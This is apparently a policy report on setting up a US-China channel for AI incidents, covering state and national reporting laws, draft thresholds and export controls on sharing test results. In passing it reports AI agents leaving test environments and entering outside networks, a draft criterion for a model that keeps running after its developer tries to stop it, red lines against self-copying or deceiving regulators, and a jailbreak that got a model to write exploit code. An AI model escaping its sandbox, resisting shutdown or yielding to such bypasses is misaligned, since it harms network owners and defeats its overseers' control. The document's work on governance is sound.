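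The 24-hour rule is faster, but the report may go to the wrong office. A company can satisfy the rule by telling any appropriate police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. A local police officer who took the call would have to realise that someone at CAISI or the Treasury also needed to know.

The public will learn little from either route. CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, and that even the versions sent to the governor and legislators may have trade secrets blacked out. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will contain only anonymised and combined figures, so it may show how often companies report but not what went wrong at any one of them.

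### What New York will add

Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026. The act uses the same list of critical safety incidents as California but allows developers only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding.

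The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to give the state a first, second and third contact person. These people must take inquiries from the new office or other government bodies. This may be the Act's most useful provision for the Dialogue. If Beijing asked Washington whether an American model was behind an intrusion, New York could give a federal official the name of someone to call at the company.

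The large developers will pay the new office's running costs. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. But the office can choose whether to forward reports to other governments, as in California.

### The victims' side

CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, would receive reports from the organisations affected by an incident. According to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), only federal civilian agencies must currently report to it. Everyone else may do so voluntarily.

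CIRCIA will change that once CISA's rule takes effect. The agency proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. In July 2026 it was aiming for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule reached the White House on 1 October. It will apply to a broad range of owners and operators in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). It is uncertain whether AI developers will be among them.

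The rule should help even if it doesn't cover developers. An electricity company that finds an intruder in its network will have 72 hours to tell CISA, whether the intruder was a person or an AI. CISA's analysts could then compare reports from several victims and notice a pattern that no single victim could see.

They would still need to find out that a model was involved. On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form, with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. An incident caused by an AI agent that had left its test environment would presumably be reported as hacking. That would be accurate, but analysts would not learn from it that no human had chosen the target.

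### Why the summer's break-ins may not have counted

None of the four incident categories in California's SB 53 clearly covers the testing incidents of 2026. If a model enters a stranger's network but injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, the event probably falls outside the first three. The fourth requires deception, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its cases. The law was already in force, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, it probably did not require the company to tell anyone.

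LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies the same weakness. Under SB 53, companies do not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law protects some employees from retaliation if they raise such concerns, but it does not protect outside firms that evaluate models. Those firms may be the first to see that a test has gone wrong, and they depend on the developer for future contracts.

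An incident channel is most valuable before harm occurs, but California's threshold is based mostly on harm that has already happened. A higher threshold does mean officials don't have to read about every instance of unusual chatbot behavior.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues studied reporting rules in AI, public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. They drew on 27 possible considerations to derive eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention.

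An assessor works through the criteria in order. The first two remove events that AI did not help to cause and events that existing laws exclude, such as military ones. The third immediately gives top priority to three kinds of event, even if nobody has been hurt: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. The fourth groups incidents that share a root cause so the assessor can judge them together. The rest cover the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, whether it can be reversed, and near misses.

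The researchers then took ten documented incidents through the framework and asked what it would have recommended on the evidence available at different times.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: needs international coordination | State-backed cyber-espionage with an AI coding tool; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a campaign to seed AI training data with propaganda |
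| Alert: worth sharing information | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework worked best for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear. Gomez and colleagues use the cases it handled less easily, along with the text of SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, to identify four ways current rules miss incidents.

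Most legal duties to report an incident begin only once harm is confirmed. A developer that discovers thieves have copied its model may have no way of learning whether anyone later dies as a result, so its duty to report may never begin. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

Current rules also treat each incident separately. At its peak, the image generator in the deepfake case produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. No single image would look like an emergency, but together they did severe harm. EU rules address this problem for banks by requiring them to count computer failures with the same cause together.

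Some thresholds, such as the EU's "serious harm to a person's health", are too vague for an engineer to apply. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are clear but exclude many smaller incidents. The bank rules again offer a compromise, with several thresholds that smaller incidents can meet, such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure lasting more than 24 hours.

Reporting systems are designed to record distinct events, but some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT. The researchers suggest tracking such figures continuously and raising an alarm when they change abnormally. This is sensible public health policy, but it has little to do with sending urgent messages to China.

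Their more basic explanation is that a reporting trigger depends on agreed definitions, which are useless unless someone has the data to apply them. A law that requires a report when a model's help leads to a death will produce very few reports if developers can't find out about the deaths and coroners can't tell that a model was involved.

The study's evidence is weaker than its conclusions suggest. The same people wrote the criteria, chose the ten incidents and judged the results, and they did not test SB 53 the same way. The paper also seems to contradict itself. It reports that grouping got the deepfake and psychological cases past the severity test, which requires level 4 out of 5, yet it reports that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. It also describes California's clause on stolen weights as covering property damage, which the enacted clause does not mention.

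The finding about confirmed harm doesn't depend on the scoring, though, because anyone can check it against the law. The summer's break-ins, for example, might have qualified for immediate escalation under the third criterion as a loss of the developer's control, but a company could reply that its model was doing its assigned task, but in the wrong place. American and Chinese officials will face the same argument when they set a threshold for warning each other.

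### CAISI's part in incident response

If a company did report a runaway model to Washington, CAISI would be the obvious office to contact. According to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, it has more contact with frontier developers than any other federal body, and the president's AI Action Plan directs it to establish standards for responding to AI incidents.

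NIST has started work on this, but much remains to be settled, as shown by *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, its programme for the workshop at which Thompson spoke. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that ordinary plans for computer incidents still work for AI agents but break down in four areas, one of which is the investigation afterwards. An agent's behaviour depends on its exact instructions, tools and settings, and unless the company saved these before the incident, nobody can reproduce what happened. An American official would then have only the company's best guess to give to Beijing.

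Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University recommended a federal incident database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, described how its members share information about threats. AI companies may therefore warn one another before any of them warns the government.

CAISI's advice on handling incidents during training and testing covers the stage at which the summer's break-ins occurred. But neither CAISI nor CISA can currently require an AI developer to report an incident.

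The California and New York laws offer a partial remedy. Both let the state accept a federal standard in place of its own reporting rule if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter, and that standard can be a guidance document or a law. CAISI could publish guidance that asks for reports within a day, including reports of escapes that hurt nobody. If the states accepted it, a company that chose to follow the guidance and then failed to would break state law. Companies could still choose the weaker state rule, so they would need a reason to choose the federal guidance, such as filing one report instead of two.

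### China's deadlines in hours

Chinese leaders have treated AI incidents as a matter for the emergency services for longer than American leaders have. Karson and Koh note that the 2025 National Emergency Response Plan puts AI incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi has repeatedly called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Officials throughout the country can see from the plan that AI incidents are part of their job, but an engineer at an AI company needs something more specific.

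China's closest equivalent to AI incident reporting rules is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *National Measures for the Administration of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, which cover cyber incidents in general and took effect on 1 November 2025. The measures sort incidents into four grades and require reports for all but the lowest.

| Who has the incident | First report | Next report, for the two highest grades |
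|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | Within 1 hour, to the regulator responsible for protecting their sector and to the police | Within half an hour, to the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security |
| Central party and state bodies | Within 2 hours, to their own cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, to the CAC |
| Other network operators | Within 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, to the CAC |

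An operator that does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and the rest later. It has 30 days after dealing with the incident to submit a full review. An operator that had taken reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none, which gives managers who fear punishment some reason to report.

CNCERT runs the reporting hotline, 12387. Its staff also coordinate the technical response, so they are well placed to notice if, for example, intrusions in three provinces look like the work of one model.

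The Ministry of Public Security, the national police, supervises the protection of critical infrastructure and investigates cybercrime. It has the officers to seize a server or question a suspect at short notice. Its involvement may also affect how Beijing first understands an incident, because detectives look for a culprit and could at first mistake an AI agent that has escaped from a test for a human intruder.

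These deadlines are far shorter than the American ones, but they were written for organisations dealing with incidents on their own networks. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agent broke into a server in Ohio and left the laboratory's systems undamaged, the laboratory would probably not have a reportable incident. TC260's practice guide on AI incidents may help the laboratory's staff grade the event, but the guide is voluntary. Karson and Koh are therefore right to call domestic incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries, despite China's strict rules for cyberattacks.

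### Which capital hears first

These differences could matter a great deal if an American AI agent got into the control network of a Chinese port. If the port counts as critical infrastructure and its staff discover a major intrusion at 10:00 a.m., the police should know by 11:00 and the CAC by 11:30. The attack would appear to come from an American company's computers.

That company may not have noticed anything yet. When it does, California will require it to report within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, or within 15 days if someone has already been hurt and the danger has passed. If the agent has only interfered with some cranes, the company may have no duty to report. CISA would not get a report from the victim either, because the victim is in China.

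In the opposite case, with a Chinese AI agent in an American power station, both governments might go days without hearing about it. CIRCIA does not require the power company to tell CISA until the new rule takes effect, and the Chinese laboratory may have no duty to tell the CAC.

Karson and Koh advise the two governments to set up the channel now, without waiting for better reporting at home, because AI is advancing quickly and the negotiations will take time. They acknowledge that poor information at home could cause confusion. In the port case, Chinese officials might use the new channel to ask what the American agent was doing, and the American official on duty might truthfully answer that Washington knew nothing about the agent. The Chinese officials would have some reason to doubt this answer because they would have the company's internet addresses.

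## Writing joint guidelines

In the port case, the two officials on the line would have less to argue about if joint guidelines already set out which events call for a message. To write such guidelines, the governments have to agree on terms in both languages, choose a few risks, set thresholds, compare tests, publish or exchange the text, and apply it at home. The order is only rough, because if drafters find that nobody can test a threshold, they will have to go back and rewrite it.

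### Agreeing on terms

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. English-speaking engineers usually say "safety" when they mean harm that a system causes by itself and "security" when they mean protection against attackers. An *anquan* incident could therefore be a model breaking out of its test environment or a thief copying a model. In a 2024 article on Chinese views of AI safety, the Carnegie Endowment chose between the two English words where the context made the meaning clear. An official reading a guideline during an emergency may not have that context.

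Even the short September agreement has more than one English wording on the Chinese side. Xinhua described a channel for "AI-related incidents", while the State Council's version uses the narrower "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, warns that the two governments can use the same words for different aims. In July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". To an American, the phrase may suggest protecting users, but it can also mean protecting China's technology industry from foreign threats.

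Kimmel also recalls that during Xi's state visit in 2015, each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping its companies compete. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement soon failed. Drafters would do better to rely on facts both sides can observe, such as which computers a model entered, what it changed, and whether its developer could stop it.

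To write joint guidelines, each government needs a lawyer, at least one tester and interpreters who know the technology. They could write a glossary that describes events instead of matching English words to Chinese ones, for example "a model acts outside the limits its operator set, and no outsider has tampered with it". Experts in Track 2 talks, who do not represent their governments, could prepare a first draft. Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, has already discussed building shared terminology in a podcast on such talks.

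### Choosing a few risks

Godek and Elmgren write in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that American and Chinese officials have kept some dialogues on shared dangers going by meeting regularly and keeping the subject narrow. The paper's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a standing forum for the two armed forces.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, propose three risks to address: AI help with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI output that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Tsinghua CISS would begin with misuse by non-state actors, which overlaps with much of this list.

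Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gives priority to loss of control. The think tank wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, starting with a narrow definition. It took the phrase from a post by China's state broadcaster, which asked Washington to separate such threats from technological competition. A shared definition could help keep chip sales and the copying of American models out of the talks. But the think tank also wants the definition to trigger steps to slow AI development, and Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September because he believed China would not pause. The governments are more likely to accept a definition that triggers a conversation instead of a slowdown.

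Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 for importance and for the chance that official talks would make progress on them. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in US-China dialogues, and six worked in Track 2 talks or AI safety. The former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined importance and feasibility, the top topics were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk.

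The sample was very small, with thirteen people drawn from one diplomat's contacts and their referrals, and none of the former officials was Chinese. The gap between the groups is still a useful warning to AI researchers, because the people who had negotiated with Beijing expected less from it.

Threat analysts can narrow the list to the harms that are plausible soon. The delegation also needs someone senior enough to tell an agency that its preferred topic will have to wait.

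### What 44 documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in documents that each country had written mainly for readers at home. In April 2024 they gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American texts, including regulations, standards, draft laws and company papers, but left out international declarations.

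Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and extracted 430 passages about a risk or a way of governing AI. Two of them independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, and "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
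|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure under unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

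The strong overlaps are on subjects that hardly anyone would oppose. Dangerous capabilities, which matter most to the Dialogue, reached only "moderate", and the two countries can mean different things by the same label. Documents from both mention help with chemical weapons. The Americans asked how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's testing academy, listed hazardous chemicals under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese tester might pass a model because it refuses to name a nerve agent, while an American tester would still check whether it could help a chemist who asked in harmless-looking steps.

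The two countries also differ on licensing. American reporting rules applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whereas China's registration rules applied to services that could sway public opinion. On audits, American companies had promised independent testing, but an Alibaba paper treated outside testers as an option for companies that could not do the work themselves.

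The study is also out of date. Its analysis of the American side relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. China's standards committee TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 standard and removed the reference in a later draft, but version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2025, covers such misuse again. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently they had coded the passages, and they caution that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable.

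Their advice on dividing the work is still sound. They recommend that the governments discuss tests related to national security and leave commercial product safety, including reliability, to international standards bodies. Bessent and He Lifeng would then have far fewer issues to cover.

### Setting thresholds

A threshold connects something people can measure to something they must do. It can apply to a model or an event. For example, a certain score on a hacking test could require extra safeguards for a model, and a power cut could require a message to the other government.

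Researchers from both countries have already endorsed the general idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of a May meeting in Singapore, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The steering committee included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen from China, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known Western AI researchers. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed, as did employees of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

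The document lists agreed risk thresholds and shared incident reporting among the needs common to every area it covers. For cyberattacks, the priorities include harder tests and shared reporting of serious incidents. For biology, they include practical limits on acceptable risk and studies of how much a model helps an attacker. For loss of control, the researchers ask for red lines clear enough for testers to apply. They think companies and governments may find it in their own interest to share thresholds, even with competitors.

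This agreement is limited. The contributors took part as individuals, and they describe the result as a scientific consensus on research, not a policy document. They agreed that thresholds are needed but did not say what the numbers should be. Two contributors came from CAICT and none from CAISI, so the Americans most likely to draft a government threshold were not involved.

Thresholds for models will be harder for the two governments to share than thresholds for events. The American cyber benchmark is classified, so US officials would need a separate public test before they could agree on a score with Beijing. Thresholds for events depend more on what a victim can see. Testers can propose a number for either kind, but a senior official has to accept the risk of false alarms or late warnings.

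### Comparing tests

Two laboratories can report different scores for the same model because one gave it more time, better tools or more attempts. Casper and Mindermann therefore want testers to document how they set up the system and the test. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compares safety tests for AI to crash tests for cars, but points out that a model can change after release, as developers update it and users discover new abilities. Any agreed result would need a date and a version number.

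Disagreement over access to models could easily derail this step. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't properly assess a system without access to it, and Asia Society's analysts say Washington may well hear this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. The testers could avoid this dispute by starting with an open-weight model that both sides can download. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory might each run the same hundred public tasks on it, swap results, and look into every task where their scores differ.

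The work carries some risk, because a good test for a dangerous ability can also show developers how to build it. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests weighing how much each exchange would improve safety against how much it would improve capability. A method that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody can measure either quantity so precisely. Testers would need a security specialist with them to make the judgment, and they could discuss their general approach instead if a direct exchange looked too risky.

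### Publishing the text and applying it at home

Diplomats then have to choose between a joint document, matching statements and a private exchange. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is a precedent for matching statements. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither made its restraint depend on the other's. A public text would let companies and other countries use the definitions. A private one could contain more detail, but engineers could not follow it without access to it.

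Each country needs a domestic body to take responsibility for the joint guidelines. In China, TC260 could turn them into a practice guide or a standard, which the CAC could refer to when companies register their services. This work would likely start in TC260's working group on AI safety, which Zhou Bowen leads, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. CAISI could publish equivalent guidance in the United States, but American companies could ignore it.

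Beijing has noticed this kind of difference. The state broadcaster's post also demanded that the United States first prove that its rules work equally well on American companies. The Center for American Progress replies that Washington has mostly done this by restricting the release of some American models while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its testing framework. This reply is weaker than it looks because the framework is secret, so Chinese officials cannot check how it works. American negotiators would have a better answer if the main companies had agreed in writing to follow the joint guidelines before the government announced them. Securing those agreements requires lawyers, as well as officials whom the companies trust.

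### Exchange, red lines or constraints

The drafters also need to know what kind of document they are writing, and American analysts disagree about this.

| | Exchange of good practice | Red lines and crisis rules | Negotiated constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Accounts of each side's tests and safeguards | Acts to avoid, events to report and agreed responses | Limits on the models either country may build or release |
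| Main staff | Testers and standards experts | Also military, intelligence and crisis officials | Also inspectors, licensing officials and analysts who track chips |
| Checking compliance | No promise to check; testers judge how serious the other side is | Mostly after an event, from evidence at the scene | Continuously, inside companies and data centres |

MacCarthy, Schonander and Sheehan favour exchange. Sheehan calls his version "AI safety in parallel", meaning that each country reduces risks because it thinks this is good for its own security, whatever the other does. He argues that even the leading scientists don't yet know how to keep more powerful systems safe, so it matters more that both countries get better at it than that they do the same things. The talks would also show each side how well the other understands a danger. If Chinese officials say they test for loss of control,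 an American tester can ask how, and can usually tell from the answer whether they have done serious work. Without these talks, leaders in both capitals are likely to assume that the other side is ignoring safety to win.

The approach requires the least work from the two bureaucracies, and neither has to verify the other's promises. But officials could easily follow it and achieve nothing. Kimmel notes that both governments may want talks mainly to look responsible or to have something to announce after a summit. Sheehan concedes that parallel work may not be enough as the technology advances.

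The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the Dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines. Brookings quotes his list, which covers AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. Officials in a crisis would then have rules to follow instead of relying on general knowledge of each other's methods. People from both countries can agree on some red lines. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western researchers named several, including AI that copies itself without permission or deceives regulators.

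MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines need more trust than the two governments have now. The 2015 hacking promise supports their view, because a red line is of little use if neither side can prove who crossed it. Triolo's list also covers the work of armies and spy agencies, which Bessent and He do not control. Some rules would be easier to check, though. A country that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid knows whether it received a warning. MacCarthy and Schonander come close to Triolo's position when they suggest that each side might commit to making contact outside scheduled meetings when something urgent happens.

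In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, Chris McGuire argues that an effective agreement is out of reach for now, because China still hopes to catch up and nobody could verify its compliance. He wants Washington to tighten export controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that China would then find American models so threatening that it would accept limits of its own in exchange for even modest limits on them. He also expects China to keep the agreement for fear that superior American models could detect cheating. Brookings describes his position differently, presenting him as wanting the Dialogue to aim for constraints on both countries' AI.

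McGuire's case is strongest on motive. The United States and the Soviet Union signed no substantive nuclear agreements until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, and he would prefer pressure to waiting for an equivalent AI disaster. But the nuclear history he cites also weakens his case, because China long refused serious arms control while it had far fewer warheads than the United States. Kimmel observes that China now seems to be racing for nuclear parity to avoid negotiating from behind, and it may respond to a wider AI gap in the same way.

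The gap has also been shrinking, at least on benchmarks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals in October, down from 9 percent in May.

Verification is the greater obstacle. The naval treaties of the 1920s could limit the tonnage of warships, but the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* points out that AI has no equivalent measure. A model's size is a poor guide to its abilities, and outsiders couldn't tell a research programme that obeyed a treaty from one that broke it, so a country that complied would fall behind one that cheated. Hardware could prove compliance without exposing company secrets, but the Singapore researchers list it as a research priority, so negotiators can't count on having it soon.

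Constraints would also require powers over models in training that neither government fully has. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings audience in October that arms control was the wrong framework for now and standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

For the next year or so, the United States and China would probably do best to exchange testing methods and agree on one firm rule for when to use the incident channel.

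### Drafting a threshold for a serious cyber incident

A first draft of the rule might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and neither government has proposed them.

> A serious AI incident in cyberspace occurs when an AI system enters a computer system in the other country without the owner's permission and does at least one of the following: (1) interrupts an essential service for 10,000 people for one hour; (2) gains the ability to operate equipment at a critical infrastructure site, whether or not it uses that ability; (3) enters a non-public government system; or (4) keeps running for 30 minutes after its developer tries to stop it. A government that learns of such an incident sends a first notice within six hours.

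The draft covers the agent in the Chinese port even if every crane is still working. It would also cover a model that entered a Chinese ministry's server, as OpenAI's model entered the Australian health-statistics service. Break-ins at ordinary companies, such as those Meta and Google reported, would usually fall below the threshold and could wait for a routine meeting.

Officials in the two capitals would still read the draft differently, starting with the title. Chinese regulators already sort cyber incidents into four grades. If a translator rendered "serious" with the name of one of those grades, Chinese officials might apply that grade's criteria instead of the ones in the draft. And if the title used *anquan* ("safety" or "security"), the Cyberspace Administration of China might expect it to cover harmful content, because the agency's AI rules first addressed political speech. If a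 model flooded the internet with false reports of a bank run, officials in Beijing could see a serious incident, while officials in Washington might see fraud or free speech and not think of using the channel.

The term "critical infrastructure" is another problem because each country decides for itself what it covers. A port terminal could be on one country's list and missing from the other's. The two sides could exchange lists of sectors without naming individual sites, since naming them would help an attacker.

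The figure of 10,000 people could mean a whole town in Vermont or a few large housing estates in Shenzhen, so it is less neutral than it looks. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask for a higher number, and an American might worry that this would leave out a rural hospital system.

The six-hour deadline would also start at different moments in the two countries. The CAC could hear about a major attack on Chinese infrastructure within an hour and a half of its discovery. In the United States, a company might first report to an office in California. If that office counts as "a government", Washington could miss the deadline before any federal official heard of the incident. If only federal officials count, Beijing could complain that American companies can delay the deadline by reporting to a state. The drafters could start the six hours when a named national office learns of the incident,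 but each country would then have to make its other offices forward reports quickly.

The hardest part of the draft is the phrase "without the owner's permission", because it also covers espionage. If the NSA or China's Ministry of State Security sent an AI agent into a foreign ministry's network, the draft would require a warning, and neither agency would send one. An exception for government operations would be more honest, but the victim could not tell whether the other government was silent because it was spying or because it did not know about the agent. Chinese officials who regard American AI companies as part of the security state would be especially suspicious of the exception.

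Before adopting any draft, each delegation could separately apply it to the same ten past or invented incidents and decide which ones require a warning. Differences between their answers would show the drafters which words to change.

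## Deciding what can be shared

To test a draft guideline against past incidents, the two delegations would have to describe those incidents to each other, and someone in each capital would have to approve the descriptions. Someone would also have to approve every test result and safety method the governments exchange between emergencies. Approval has to be quick because companies replace their models every few months, and a finding that spends half a year in review may describe a model that few people still use.

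### Six kinds of information

The official who clears a document has to weigh what the other country would gain for safety against what it would gain as a rival.

| Information | Gain for safety | Gain for a rival | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| General methods, such as how to tell that a model has noticed it is being tested | Better tests of its own models | Usually little | Send or publish |
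| Test results | Early warning of a danger its own models may soon pose | A measure of how good an unreleased product is | Send for released models, summarise for others |
| Safeguard designs, such as a filter for dangerous biology questions | A defence it can copy | Hints on how to get past the original | Send the principle, withhold the settings |
| Vulnerabilities in software or in a model's safeguards | Time to repair a flaw before criminals use it | A way into systems that nobody has repaired yet | Send with the repair |
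| Access to a model | A check on the developer's claims, and help finding flaws in its own networks | A hacking tool, and answers it can use to train its own models | Refuse for the most capable models |
| Intelligence, such as who has tried to misuse a model | Names of people to stop | Clues to how the other side spies | Withhold, except for a specific warning |

What to share should also depend on what the other country can already do. In June, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Alarmed, the US government cut off foreign users. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Withholding the demonstration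 from Beijing would therefore have protected very little.

### What American law restricts

Classification is the strictest limit. The agency that classified a fact normally decides who may see it, so CAISI can't release an NSA finding on its own authority. The classification rules are stricter still for nuclear weapon design. Under the Atomic Energy Act, such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it classified, and the government may give it to another country only under a formal agreement. The United States has no such agreement with China, so the Energy Department can't share its most useful nuclear test results with Beijing.

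Export controls cover a wider range of material. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical information need a licence before they go abroad. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A company that asks a Chinese engineer in its San Francisco office to help prepare a briefing for the Dialogue may therefore need a licence to share the technical material with that engineer.

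Published information is generally exempt. If CAISI posts a testing method on its public website, Chinese testers can read it without a licence. Publishing is the easiest way to share general methods, but it is unsuitable for anything that would help a terrorist.

#### The June order

The rules for AI models are much less settled. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a less safeguarded version for trusted cyber-defenders. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation.

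Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The R Street Institute points out that a user can hide their location with ordinary software, and that an American could forward the model's answers to a foreigner.

The department probably did not have the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, which BIS has traditionally taken to mean handing over something like source code. A person who types a question into Fable sees an answer but never the model's code or weights. The same rules exclude finished software from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. That exclusion would weaken any reply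 from Commerce that a rival could collect enough answers to train its own model. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from everywhere.

On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic was still consulting the government about which organisations could use Mythos 5 two weeks later, when Brookings wrote that the government was still restricting the model. Brookings was right about access but not about the export order. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed, without setting criteria for deciding whether either had happened.

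Since then BIS has removed the only standing category that covered model weights. The Biden administration created the category in January 2025, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule containing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule deleted the category on 19 November. Officials can no longer look up whether a type of model needs a licence, but BIS could still impose a licence requirement on a particular model by private letter, with effect the same day. Anyone who clears a demonstration for Chinese visitors should therefore check with BIS on the day.

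The same rule contains the November limits on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres. They apply above a threshold equal to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than two teams would need to run the same tests on an open-weight model. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Bessent's department therefore helped write the latest limit on China's computing power while he was leading the Dialogue, so his staff should at least know where the limits are.

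#### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology covered by the export rules. BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in March 2025. An engineer at an American company may still discuss a published paper with a BAAI researcher, but would probably need a licence to share unpublished test software covered by the rules.

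BAAI's listing could also affect organisations that are not on the list. In 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended that rule for a year. Under the suspension notice (Federal Register, 2025), the rule returns on 10 November 2026. Before anyone sends anything to a Chinese laboratory, an American lawyer would have to find out who owns the laboratory and whether BIS has changed that date.

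### The dispute over access to American models

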